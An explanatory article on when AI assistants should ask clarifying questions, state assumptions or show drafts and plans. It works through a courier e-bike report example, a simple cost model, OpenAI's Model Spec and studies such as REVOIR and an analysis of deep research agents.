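# Drafting with stated assumptions: how AI assistants combine asking with showing

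## Asking, showing and the forms between them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language and return answers, documents or working code. People often leave out details the assistant needs. It can ask for them, or guess and show a result. The forms in between include a draft with its guesses listed, a few questions before a long job, and a plan that the user approves before the work begins.

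Suppose a manager at a delivery company types "Write a report on electric bikes for our couriers." This request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the assistant needs in order to know which result the user wants. Each missing detail is a gap, and this request has at least four.

Countries draw the legal line between a bicycle and a moped at different speeds and motor powers, so a fast model that suits couriers in one city may need a number plate and insurance in another. The bikes worth comparing depend on the budget: at €1,500 a bike, the report is about sturdy commuter models and how long their batteries last, and at €6,000 it is about cargo bikes. If the company plans to buy, the main table should show purchase price, repairs and resale value, but if it plans to lease, the manager needs monthly rates, contract lengths and a note on who pays for stolen bikes. The report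 also depends on its reader, since a finance director wants two pages with a total at the bottom, while the couriers would rather know about range, weight and where to charge.

These reports could all be free of errors, but a manager who wants to lease would have little use for one on buying. Even with only two options for each of the four gaps, those nine words could lead to 2⁴ = 16 different reports.

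Carelessness explains only part of this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, even where the assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. A manager in Rotterdam doesn't write "in the Netherlands" because it's obvious to her that her couriers are there. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first and final wording of researchers' queries to a deep research agent, an AI system that searches and reads many sources on its own and returns a long report with citations. They sorted the missing information into scope (period, place, population), terminology (the precise technical word) and preferences (criteria, comparisons, format). The couriers' country falls under scope and the intended reader under preferences. "Electric bikes" might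 be a gap in terminology, if the manager means cargo bikes.

### Five replies to one request

Suppose the manager does work in Rotterdam and wants to lease, but the assistant's best guess is that she wants to buy. The replies below differ in what she has to do next and in when the wrong guess can be discovered.

The assistant can send nothing but questions:

> Which country do your couriers work in? How much can you spend per bike? Do you want to buy or lease? Who will read the report?

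These are clarifying questions, which ask the user for missing information. The manager gets nothing until she has written four answers. The assistant learns that she wants to lease before it has done any work, but only because it asked. If it had left out the third question, she might never have mentioned leasing, and the mistake would have shown up in the finished report.

Or it can go straight to the result:

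> Electric bikes for the courier fleet. We recommend mid-range cargo bikes at about €4,000 each. The table compares five models on sale in the Netherlands by price, yearly repairs and resale value after five years. [The full report follows.]

A draft is a full or partial version of the result, which the assistant shows so that the user can react to it. This one rests on silent assumptions, which are guesses about gaps that the assistant acts on without stating them. The manager has to infer them from the report. The phrase "resale value" suggests that the assistant assumed a purchase, but nothing indicates that a leasing table is missing. She may notice the assumption while reading, or only when the supplier's invoice arrives. Accepting an AI output that contains an error the user could have found is known as overreliance, and it is more likely when a report is fluent and its assumptions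 are hidden.

The same report can carry a short preface:

> I have assumed that your couriers ride in the Netherlands, that you want to buy, that you can spend about €4,000 per bike and that your managing director will read this. If any of that is wrong, tell me and I will rework the report. [The same report follows.]

Each item in the preface is a stated assumption, a guess that the assistant made to fill a gap and told the user about. The manager now has to compare four guesses with what she already knows and object to any that are wrong. She can catch the misunderstanding in the first lines she reads, although the assistant has already written the report by then. How much she gains over the silent draft depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that the user notices a wrong assumption, and the redo cost, which is the time and money it then takes to correct the result. The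 assistant can infer very little from her silence, because she may agree with all four guesses or may have skipped the preface.

For a job that takes a while, the assistant can ask a little and then start:

> This will take me about half an hour, so I have two questions first. Which country do your couriers work in, and do you want to buy or lease? After that I will research and write the report without interrupting you again.

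Up-front questions are a few clarifying questions that the assistant asks once, before a long task begins. Many people know this pattern from deep research in ChatGPT. The manager writes one line and then waits. Leasing comes up before the work starts, but the budget and the intended reader don't, so the assistant has to guess at both, and the manager may not notice a wrong guess until the report arrives.

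Finally, the assistant can show how it means to proceed:

> I would take four steps. (1) Collect the Dutch rules for electric bikes. (2) Compare five cargo bikes between €3,000 and €5,000. (3) Work out the cost of buying and maintaining them over five years. (4) Write a four-page summary for management. Shall I go ahead, or would you change something?

In plan review, the user reads, edits or approves the assistant's proposed steps before the assistant carries them out. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, gives an example (OpenAI, 2025). A user asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback and post a summary to a public blog. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant proposes four steps, which include showing the post before publication, and asks how that sounds. The courier manager can catch the error in step 3, before any research has happened,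 if she sees what the step implies. If step 3 had been "compare the costs", it would have fitted both buying and leasing, and she would have approved it without noticing the misunderstanding.

A rule from the Model Spec, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, lets assistants use any combination of asking, stating or confirming assumptions, answering on the most likely interpretation and suggesting what further information would help. The assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. The default favours showing. The assistant should typically make an attempt and tell the user what would improve it, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the request is too unclear or too thin to work from. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention clarifying questions.

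### Guesses about wishes and doubts about facts

A careful courier report might include both "I have assumed that you want to buy" and "I could not confirm that the city will keep its subsidy next year." In both sentences, the assistant admits it does not know something, but the manager can settle only the first, by saying whether she wants to buy. Settling the second takes more searching or a phone call to the city.

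A stated assumption is about what the user wants, while a statement of factual uncertainty is about what is true. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an assistant that knows everything about electric bikes, prices and subsidies. It would not need the sentence about the subsidy, but it would still have to guess whether this manager wants to buy.

The country is a slightly awkward case, since where the couriers ride is a fact rather than a preference. It still counts as a gap because it determines which report the manager wants, and she already knows the answer.

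OpenAI's Model Spec also has one guideline on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions and a separate one on expressing uncertainty, according to the list of headings in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI ties expressing uncertainty to honesty. An assistant could meet that standard by adding a caveat to every doubtful figure and still write sixteen pages about buying for someone who wants to lease.

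### What questions demand and what drafts conceal

A clarifying question works only if the user already knows the answer and can put it into words. When the assistant asks "How much can you spend per bike?", the manager may have no figure in mind. She may want the report to find out what a sensible figure would be. If she types "about €2,000" just to get past the question, the assistant will treat her guess as a firm limit and leave out every cargo bike.

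*Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) argues that this situation is common because people prefer quick action to slow reflection, often cannot picture what kinds of help the assistant could give, and recognise much of what they want only once they see possibilities or run into constraints. It is a position paper that draws mainly on earlier behavioural research, and it does not measure how often this happens. It also criticises much machine-learning research for treating the user as an oracle who knows the answer and only has to be asked. A simulated user, which is a language model that plays the user in an experiment, can be such an oracle by design, because an experimenter who gives it a complete brief ensures that it always knows details such as the budget.

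Drafts, by contrast, require almost nothing from the user in advance, but they can hide the choices made in writing them. Jo and colleagues add that an early draft commits to one interpretation and can anchor the user, so that later edits stay close to the first version. The manager who receives a report on buying bikes may spend an hour improving its table of resale values without asking whether the company should own them at all.

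Each of the mixed forms partly fixes one or both of these problems. A stated assumption shows the manager that there was a choice and gives her a concrete guess to reject, which is easier than composing an answer. Up-front questions limit how much she has to put into words. A plan exposes at least some choices while they are still easy to change. But all of these forms are limited by what the assistant notices. It cannot ask about a gap it has not noticed, or state an assumption it does not know it has made.

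### Librarians and prototypes

Reference librarians faced the trouble with questions long before people typed requests to computers. In 1968, Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* drew on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe four stages of an inquiry. It starts as a "visceral" need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. It becomes a "conscious" need, which the person could describe in a rambling way, and then a "formalized" need, a rational statement of the question. The librarian hears the "compromised" need, which is the question recast to suit what the person thinks the library can supply. "Write a report on electric bikes" might be a compromised version of a need such as "our vans keep getting stuck and deliveries are late."

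Taylor thought the librarian's skill lay in working back from the compromised question to the earlier ones. The librarians he interviewed listened for five things: the subject, the motive, the inquirer's background, how the inquiry fits the library's files, and what kind of answer the person will accept. Most of them thought the motive was critical. Taylor observed that people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it. He mentions a request for a directory address that turned into a search on molds. The librarians also mixed asking with showing. They might break off the conversation, make a brief search and come back with "Is this what you mean?" This evidence is testimony from practitioners, and Taylor noted that there was no quantitative data on the process.

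Software engineers debated the same choice: whether to write down in full what a program should do or to build a rough working version, a prototype, and learn from it. In Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, seven student teams built the same interactive tool for estimating software costs. Four teams wrote specifications first, and three had to have a prototype running midway through the ten weeks. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, report that the prototyping teams needed about 45 percent less effort and wrote about 40 percent less code, and that their products earned nearly the same total score, 18.23 out of 40 against 18.17. The specified products scored higher on functionality (6.08 against 4.78 out of 10) and robustness, while the prototyped ones scored higher on ease of use (4.67 against 3.25) and ease of learning.

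Boehm and his co-authors recommended a mix of prototyping and specifying for most large projects and many small ones, but their experiment was small for such broad advice. The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, an average of 53 months compared with 36, which may account for part of the saving in effort. The experimenters did the scoring themselves, so the study provides little evidence about clients who cannot explain what they want.

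A follow-up at Aalborg University in 1990 tested the mix directly, with five students in two teams. Their products averaged 28 out of 40. But they also had better computers, fewer competing courses and partly different judges, and they spent 743 hours per team, compared with 325 for the prototyping teams, so Mathiassen and colleagues rightly decline to call the findings conclusive. Their theoretical point has held up better. They argue that experimenting reduces uncertainty but produces new material to analyse, while analysis simplifies the world and so creates new uncertainty that calls for experiment. For example, a twenty-page draft may settle whether the manager wants to lease, but she then has to check all twenty pages.

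Berry and Wing (1984) suggested in *Specifying and Prototyping* that thinking carefully about a problem a second time may matter more than the form of the first pass. Programmers get that second pass when they write the final program, whether they began with a specification or a prototype. The same could be true of up-front questions and plans. If so, an assistant that worked through the courier request twice on its own would gain part of the benefit, though it still would not learn that the manager wants to lease.

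## When a stated assumption costs less than a question

The Rotterdam manager can tell the assistant that she wants to lease either by answering a question or by objecting to a draft. A simple model, with invented numbers for illustration, can help work out which takes less of her time.

Take one gap, whether to buy or lease, and count everything in minutes of the manager's time:

- *p* is the chance that the assistant's guess is right.
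- *q* is the cost of answering a question, including the interruption.
- *r* is the cost of reading the note that states the assumption.
- *d* is the detection rate.
- *f* is the redo cost.
- *h* is the harm done by a wrong guess that she never notices.

Asking costs *q*, as long as she knows the answer. A draft with a stated assumption costs *r* every time. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, she either notices and pays *f*, or misses it and pays *h*. The expected cost is therefore

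*r* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

The same formula covers a silent draft, with *r* = 0 and a lower *d*.

Suppose the guess is right 80% of the time, a question takes two minutes, the note takes 12 seconds to read (*r* = 0.2), a correction takes five minutes and an unnoticed error wastes an hour.

| Situation | Ask | Draft with stated assumption | Silent draft (*d* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
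| Short report, *d* = 0.95 | 2 | 1.75 | 7.6 |
| Short report, *d* = 0.8 | 2 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Long report, *f* = 45, *d* = 0.95 | 2 | 9.35 | 10.8 |

In the first row, the stated assumption takes a quarter of a minute less than the question. It takes longer than the question once the manager misses one wrong guess in five. Each miss adds an hour and a question takes only two minutes, so she has to be a very reliable reader for the stated assumption to save time. The break-even is near *d* = 0.93.

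The choice between a draft with a note and a silent draft is much clearer. The note takes 0.2 minutes, and each percentage point it adds to the detection rate saves 0.11 minutes, so it saves time overall if it raises detection by about two percentage points or more. An assistant that has decided not to ask should nearly always say what it assumed.

The last row covers a long task, where a wrong guess means 45 minutes of new research and rereading. Stating the assumption takes the manager 9.35 minutes on average, and would still take 9.2 if the manager noticed every error, so better wording wouldn't make it as quick as asking. For that, the assistant would have to guess right about 96% of the time.

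Some mistakes cannot be corrected. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that is unsure whom to phone, where asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. Noticing the error after the call has gone through doesn't undo it, so *f* is as large as *h*. With the numbers above, acting would then take 12.2 minutes, compared with two for asking.

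### Missing answers and multiple gaps

So far the manager has known the answer. A programmer writing on Microsoft's developer blog says that when people don't, they stare at the dialog box and try to cancel out of it. He advises, "don't ask questions the user can't answer."

Suppose three managers in ten have not decided between buying and leasing. If they reply "I don't know" to a question, the assistant has used two minutes and still has to state its guess. They also have little to check a stated assumption against, so suppose they notice a wrong one only half the time. Averaged over all ten managers, asking about a short report now takes 4.0 minutes and stating an assumption takes 3.2. The undecided managers might instead type an answer just to get past the question. If that answer is wrong half the time and the assistant treats it as settled, the average for asking rises to 6.9 minutes.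 A draft might also help them find out what they want, which the formula leaves out.

For a long report, asking still wins if the undecided managers admit it (5.2 minutes against 9.8).

An assistant is more likely to guess something wrong when a request has several gaps. Eight independent guesses that are each right 90% of the time are all right only 43% of the time, so 57% of reports built on them need some correction. If one round of rework fixes everything, the expected rework time is about three minutes when a round takes five minutes and about 26 minutes when it takes 45. Asking eight questions at two minutes each would take 16 minutes.

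The wrong guesses are probably not independent, though, because a company that is unusual in one respect is often unusual in others. When errors cluster in this way, more reports are entirely right, and the reports with errors contain several. The average is 0.8 wrong guesses per report whether or not the errors are independent.

The assistant can calculate separately for each gap whether to ask a question or state an assumption. Here is the courier request with *q* = 2, *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.95, assuming the assistant collects prices for a wide range of bikes, so a new budget only requires a new table.

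| Gap | *p* | *f* | *h* | Cost of stating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.98 | 45 | 60 | 1.12 | State |
| Buy or lease | 0.8 | 45 | 60 | 9.35 | Ask |
| Budget | 0.7 | 5 | 60 | 2.53 | Ask |
| Reader | 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 1.35 | State |

Asking all four questions takes 8 minutes, stating all four assumptions takes 14.3, and the mixed rule takes 6.5. Whether to ask about the budget is a close call. If more than about one manager in five has no figure in mind, the wasted questions take more time than asking saves, and the assistant should state an assumption about the budget too.

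The table also treats every question as a separate interruption, which is probably wrong. Suppose the manager spends 1.5 of the two minutes stopping other work and returning to it, and only half a minute answering. Once the assistant has interrupted to ask about leasing, each further question adds half a minute, less than stating any of the other assumptions would add. The assistant should then ask all four questions at once, for a total of 3.5 minutes. So under the mixed rule, the assistant tends to ask several questions together or none, unless the questions are hard to answer.

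### The value of a question

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. If the manager could not respond to the report, a wrong guess would waste an hour in 20% of cases, so knowing her answer beforehand would save 12 minutes on average. If she can correct the report afterwards and notices 95% of errors, the same answer saves only 1.55 minutes, plus the 0.2 minutes for the note. Asking first is worth much less in the second case because the draft brings out nearly the same information.

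Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), where "mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. His example, LookOut, read email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the reader wanted to schedule a meeting. It left the reader alone if the probability was below one threshold, went ahead with the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked if it was in between. Horvitz derived the thresholds from the expected utility of each response. LookOut had to guess whether the reader wanted help at all, but the courier manager has already asked for a report, so only the upper threshold matters for her. At *d* = 0.95, the assistant should state its guess about a short report if *p* is above roughly 0.77.

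Email scheduling has a fairly short list of possible goals, while a request for a report can mean almost anything. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt the calculation to language models. They trace the underlying idea to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). Their method, REVOIR, works like this in their main experiment:

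1. A language model writes five hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question it simulates the answer that a user would give under each hypothesis.
3. It updates the weights after each simulated answer, produces the result it would then give, and scores that result against the hypotheses.
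4. It compares the best question with answering straight away.

The assistant asks if and only if the value of asking, V(ask), is greater than the value of acting, V(act). V(ask) is the expected quality of the result after the user's answer, minus the time and effort of asking and answering. V(act) is the expected quality of the result if the assistant acts now, minus the time and effort the result takes from the user. If the user can correct the result, V(act) also includes the expected value of a second attempt, minus the time and effort of writing the correction.

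When the user cannot correct the result, the only reason for an ideal assistant not to ask a question is the cost of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include a version of the standard proof that, apart from this cost, a question can't make the result worse on average. Whatever the user answers, the assistant could still choose the result it would have chosen without asking, so on average its best choice after the answer is at least as good as its best choice before. But asking gains nothing if the assistant would produce the same report regardless of the answer.

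The method differs here from a common alternative, which is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the manager wants to buy the bikes rather than lease them, and has no idea which of five colours she wants. Its uncertainty is 2.32 bits about colour and 0.72 bits about whether she wants to buy or lease. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about colour, even if no sentence of the report depended on it.

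### Ambiguous questions with a user who can object

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, each paired with several possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini played the user and, given the correct meaning, answered the assistant's questions accordingly. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, while in the other the simulated user could then accept or correct it. A language-model judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

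With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and no corrections, the results looked like this:

| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tightest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loosest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, tightest word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, loosest word budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 5.63 | 0.564 |
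| Assistant shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

An assistant that was shown the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619, so questions could not help much. REVOIR scored 0.042 higher than a direct answer after about two questions, and gained another 0.016 after three or four more. Among methods that didn't see the answer, a simpler one scored highest. It drew 20 samples from the model, used a majority vote among them to decide whether to ask, and then picked the best sample. It asked about as many questions as REVOIR did on its loosest budget but used considerably more computation.

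REVOIR's advantage was clearer once the simulated user could make corrections. It used two to four clarifications (questions plus corrections) per conversation and scored 0.56 to 0.57. The information-gain method's best score was 0.58, with 6.9 clarifications, while REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6. A method that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level used up to 12 and still scored lower than REVOIR. Of the methods compared on this model, only REVOIR used fewer clarifications in total when the user could make corrections. The others couldn't account for the fact that the user would object to a wrong answer without being asked.

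Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low" without REVOIR did not produce the same behaviour. The model asked for very few clarifications, and its correctness improved only a little and unevenly. The experimenters found similar patterns in other reasoning models and suggest that models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

They also ran the method on ADAPT, a text simulation of household cooking in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. The user could not correct anything in this test, so the results support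 choosing questions carefully but don't show whether a draft can replace questions.

The test with corrections is the closest match to the courier report, but its results may not fully carry over because its conditions favoured drafts. Answering a factual question a second time takes seconds, so a wrong first answer caused little delay. The simulated user also had an exact goal and the task of checking each answer against it.

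REVOIR makes a similar assumption internally. To save computation, it sets the probability of a correction to one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, so a weight of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of correction. This is equivalent to setting *d* = 1 in the cost model, where the chance of a correction is (1 − *p*) × *d*. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that the method was reasonably robust when they made the simulated user inattentive, and they name tests with real users as an important next step. A manager who skims twenty pages between meetings may be inattentive in ways that a prompt doesn't reproduce.

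The experiment also used an unusual cost function, in which a message had no cost up to a word limit and a rising cost beyond it. With a limit of 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, "Do you want to buy or lease?" has no cost, however busy the manager is. This helps explain why REVOIR asked five or more questions on its looser budgets. The method accepts other cost functions, so someone could add a cost for each interruption.

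REVOIR's design has two further limits. It looks only one step ahead and assumes it will act right after the next answer, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one. It also chooses between asking and answering, with no separate option for an answer with stated assumptions, so the experiments don't measure what a note at the top of a draft adds.

### OpenAI's rule without the numbers

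The clarification rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes the same trade-off in ordinary language. The *Model Spec* says that trivial questions may waste the user's time and "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct." Its examples of mistakes that justify more care include a mistaken financial transaction and a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex.

OpenAI had also updated the document in December 2025, before the August 2026 revision, and didn't mention this rule in that summary either. But in both summaries it mentions small edits that it doesn't list.

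The examples in the October text fit the cost model fairly well. When someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant a different one. A user who meant Minnesota will see the mistake in the first line, and a new list takes seconds. But when someone asks for the roster of "the giants" with no context, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask which team, because the name fits two American teams and one Japanese one. Mistakes are about as easy to notice and fix in both cases, so the difference must lie mainly in *p*, the probability that the assumption is right. If a correction takes half a minute, a question takes a quarter of a minute and the user always notices a mistake, the break-even is *p* = 0.5. The New York assumption is plausibly above that, but perhaps no single Giants team is. If the assistant remembers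 that the user follows the San Francisco Giants, *p* rises and it can answer directly.

For a Valentine's card to a husband, the assistant should first ask about the tone and any special memories. It has almost no chance of guessing a couple's memories, and a card that opens with "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" leaves the user to write the personal part.

In a programming example, by contrast, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and asks for only valid code in return. The assistant should not ask where the code will run. In OpenAI's preferred reply, it states its assumption in a comment at the top, which says that the code is for Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript outside a browser. A question could cause an error, because another program may be waiting to run whatever the assistant returns.

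The cost model leaves out two parts of the rule. Before it asks, the assistant should try to fill the gap from context or trusted sources such as files and web pages. If the company's website suggests that it owns its vans, the probability that it wants to buy may rise from 80% to 95% without taking any of the manager's time. Stating the guess would then take an average of 0.6 minutes of the manager's time for the short report and 2.5 for the long one, so asking is still slightly better for the long report. The assistant should also start preliminary work while it waits for an answer, where feasible. It could collect the Dutch rules for electric bikes before it knows whether the company will buy or lease.

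OpenAI's clarification rule doesn't account for the detection rate. An assumption "that the user can correct" takes little of the user's time only if she does correct it when it's wrong. With the numbers for the short report, an assistant that followed the rule for a user with *d* = 0.6 would take up 5.6 minutes of her time to save her a two-minute question.

The Model Spec is also partly a statement of intent, since OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. When *SpecEval* tested an earlier generation of models against their own developers' published rules, OpenAI's score was 0.759 out of 1, with an OpenAI model as the judge. That score is an average over all the rules, so the score for this rule could be much higher or lower.

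### Estimating *p*, *d* and *h*

All of these calculations need numbers that the assistant doesn't have. Microsoft's guideline on ambiguous commands calls for systems that can compute their own uncertainty, which here means estimating *p*. How well language models can do that is a separate research question, but for short tasks a moderate error in *p* matters little. If the assistant believes that its guess is 80% likely to be right and the true figure is 70%, the stated assumption takes 2.5 minutes, while a question would have taken two. The difference is small because the two options take almost the same time near the break-even point. Overconfidence matters more for the long report, where the stated assumption takes 13.9 minutes if the true figure is 70%.

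Errors in *h* are harder to bound. The assistant may think it is writing background reading when the manager is about to order forty bikes. If an unnoticed error wastes ten hours instead of one, the expected time lost to the stated assumption about the short report rises from 1.75 minutes to 7.15. The assistant often doesn't know what the report is for, but the manager does, so asking about its purpose could be more useful than asking about the budget.

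The detection rate seems to me the worst of the three, because the assistant can't learn it from its own record. A developer who checks the logs sees only the corrections that users make. Suppose users correct 4% of stated assumptions. The guesses might be right 96% of the time, with users catching every error, or right 80% of the time, with users catching one error in five. Using the figures from the short report, users lose an average of 0.4 minutes per assumption in the first case and ten minutes in the second. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask users what they wanted, or plant wrong assumptions and count how many people object.

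Users also differ in *q*. A manager at her desk might answer a question in half a minute, in which case the assistant should ask even about the short report. If she is out with the couriers and sees the question two hours later, the delay may be a far bigger burden than the typing. At *q* = 10, stating the assumption saves an expected 0.65 minutes over asking, even for the long report. Expected minutes also may not be what she cares about. In the short-report case, a stated assumption leaves a 1% chance of an error that nobody notices, and a cautious manager might be glad to answer a question to remove that risk.

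In REVOIR, the user decides this by setting the word limits. OpenAI classes its clarification rule as a "guideline", which context or a user's history can override without an explicit command. If a manager has typed "just get on with it" three times this month, the assistant can infer a good deal about *q*, but not whether today's report will decide what the company buys.

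## How assistants notice a gap and what they do about it

The cost model starts from a list of gaps, but the assistant has to draw up that list itself. For the courier request, the work breaks down roughly like this:

1. The assistant notices that the request gives no country, budget or reader and doesn't mention buying or leasing.
2. For each gap, it judges whether it could find the answer somewhere. The company's website probably gives an address in Rotterdam, but it won't reveal whether the manager would rather lease.
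3. If only the manager can fill the gap, the assistant asks her, states a guess or guesses silently.

If the assistant never considers leasing at step 1, the manager sees the same report as if it had considered leasing and not mentioned it. The difference matters to a developer because an instruction to mention assumptions might help in the second case but would do nothing in the first.

At step 2, the assistant can mistakenly ask for something it could find itself or search for something only the user knows. Asking for the country wastes the manager's time if her email signature ends in "Rotterdam". Searching the web for her budget will turn up what other companies spend, and the assistant may treat that as her answer. Wen and colleagues argue that deep research agents should separate what further searching can settle from what only the user can supply, but the agents in their experiments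 rarely did so.

### What deep research agents miss

Wen and colleagues identified three kinds of missing information (scope, terminology and preferences) in two weeks of logs from three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, who used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work. If a report wasn't what they wanted, the researchers rewrote the whole query and tried again until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope, 37% lacked terminology and 33% lacked preferences, and about a fifth lacked more than one kind.

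These percentages are based on only three researchers, and a manager ordering a business report may leave out different things. The experimenters also kept only conversations in which the first attempt had failed, so the logs don't measure how often an incomplete query works well enough.

They then reversed the process. They took complete questions from three standard sets of test questions (ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench) and had a language model remove the scope, replace technical terms with vague ones, remove the preferences, or do all three. To check that the results looked natural, they rewrote the researchers' final queries in the same way and asked GPT-4o to tell these rewrites from the researchers' real first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in the other, not far above guessing.

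Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, which are fairly small models trained for deep research, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report against a rubric listing what a good answer to the *complete* question should cover, so an accurate report on the wrong subject would score badly. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and compare complete questions with ones missing all three kinds of information.

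| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 → 0.294 | 0.477 → 0.308 | 0.457 → 0.258 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.840 → 0.334 | 0.438 → 0.207 | 0.431 → 0.259 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 → 0.215 | 0.524 → 0.377 | 0.391 → 0.214 |

The agents lost between 26% and 65% of their score. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also caused clear losses in most cases. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less, but scientific questions contain few preferences. Only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions had any to remove. The courier report depends much more on preferences.

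No agent could have avoided all of this loss without asking, because nobody can infer a deleted detail for certain. The scores measure how far an agent's default interpretation is from what a particular user wanted.

Checking citations would not have revealed that a question was underspecified. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to. For DR Tulu it was 50.5% with complete questions and 50.9% with fully underspecified ones, and for GPT-5.4 it was 70.9% and 68.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. If the same holds for the courier report, a manager who needed a report on leasing but received one on buying will find its sources about as sound as those in the report she needed.

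Agents did search differently when the question was incomplete. They moved between subtopics more often and narrowed their searches less. More of their search terms appeared in neither the question nor any document they had read, so those terms probably came from the model's training. An agent working on the courier report might add "purchase price" to a search because articles about company bikes tend to discuss it. Wen and colleagues suggest that a high share of such terms could indicate missing information, which would let an agent notice a gap after starting work.

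To see whether the agents had recognised the problem, the experimenters sorted each run by its reasoning and final answer. "Ask" means that the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering, "Assume" that it stated an assumption and went ahead, and "Unaware" that it showed no sign of noticing anything. GPT-5.4 mini did the sorting, and it agreed closely with human labels on a sample of about 192 responses. These are the results for fully underspecified questions on two of the benchmarks:

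| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

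GPT-5.4 gave no sign of noticing a gap in about three quarters of its ResearchQA runs, so even a perfect rule for choosing between questions and stated assumptions would have helped in only the remaining quarter.

On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked in 9.5% of runs when a technical term had been made vague, but in only 1.7% when the scope had been removed. One plausible reason is that a vague term is easy to notice, while a question without its scope can look complete. For example, one question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. With the mention of the tonsillectomy removed, it still reads as a normal question about a drug. DR Tulu answered that version mainly with material on bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Similarly, "Write a report on electric bikes for our couriers" looks complete even though it doesn't specify a country.

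These figures may not carry over to commercial deep research products. Wen and colleagues left out closed systems because they couldn't inspect the searches, and they didn't tell their agents that a question might be incomplete.

### Why runs with stated assumptions scored lower

One result seems to count against stated assumptions. Wen and colleagues tested four conditions (no scope, no technical terms, no preferences, and none of the three), and Assume runs lost more quality than Unaware runs in three of them.

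That doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because the experimenters did not randomly assign which runs would state one. The agents stated one when they noticed a gap, and they may notice mainly the severe gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 questions have a mild gap that lowers the score by 0.1 points and 20 have a severe gap that lowers it by 0.4, whatever the agent writes about it. If the agent notices 10% of the mild gaps and 60% of the severe ones, its Assume runs lose 0.28 points on average and its Unaware runs lose 0.13. The Assume runs look more than twice as bad even though stating the assumption had no effect. Wen and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

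In one of their examples, the complete question asked how temperature affects the formation and lifespan of trapping nets in *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. The incomplete version replaced the name with "a fungus". DR Tulu wrote that it would interpret trapping nets in "two closely related, evidence-rich systems" and discussed a different group of worm-trapping fungi, along with structures in the fruiting bodies of mushrooms. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Without the sentence about the two systems, the answer would still have been about the wrong fungi.

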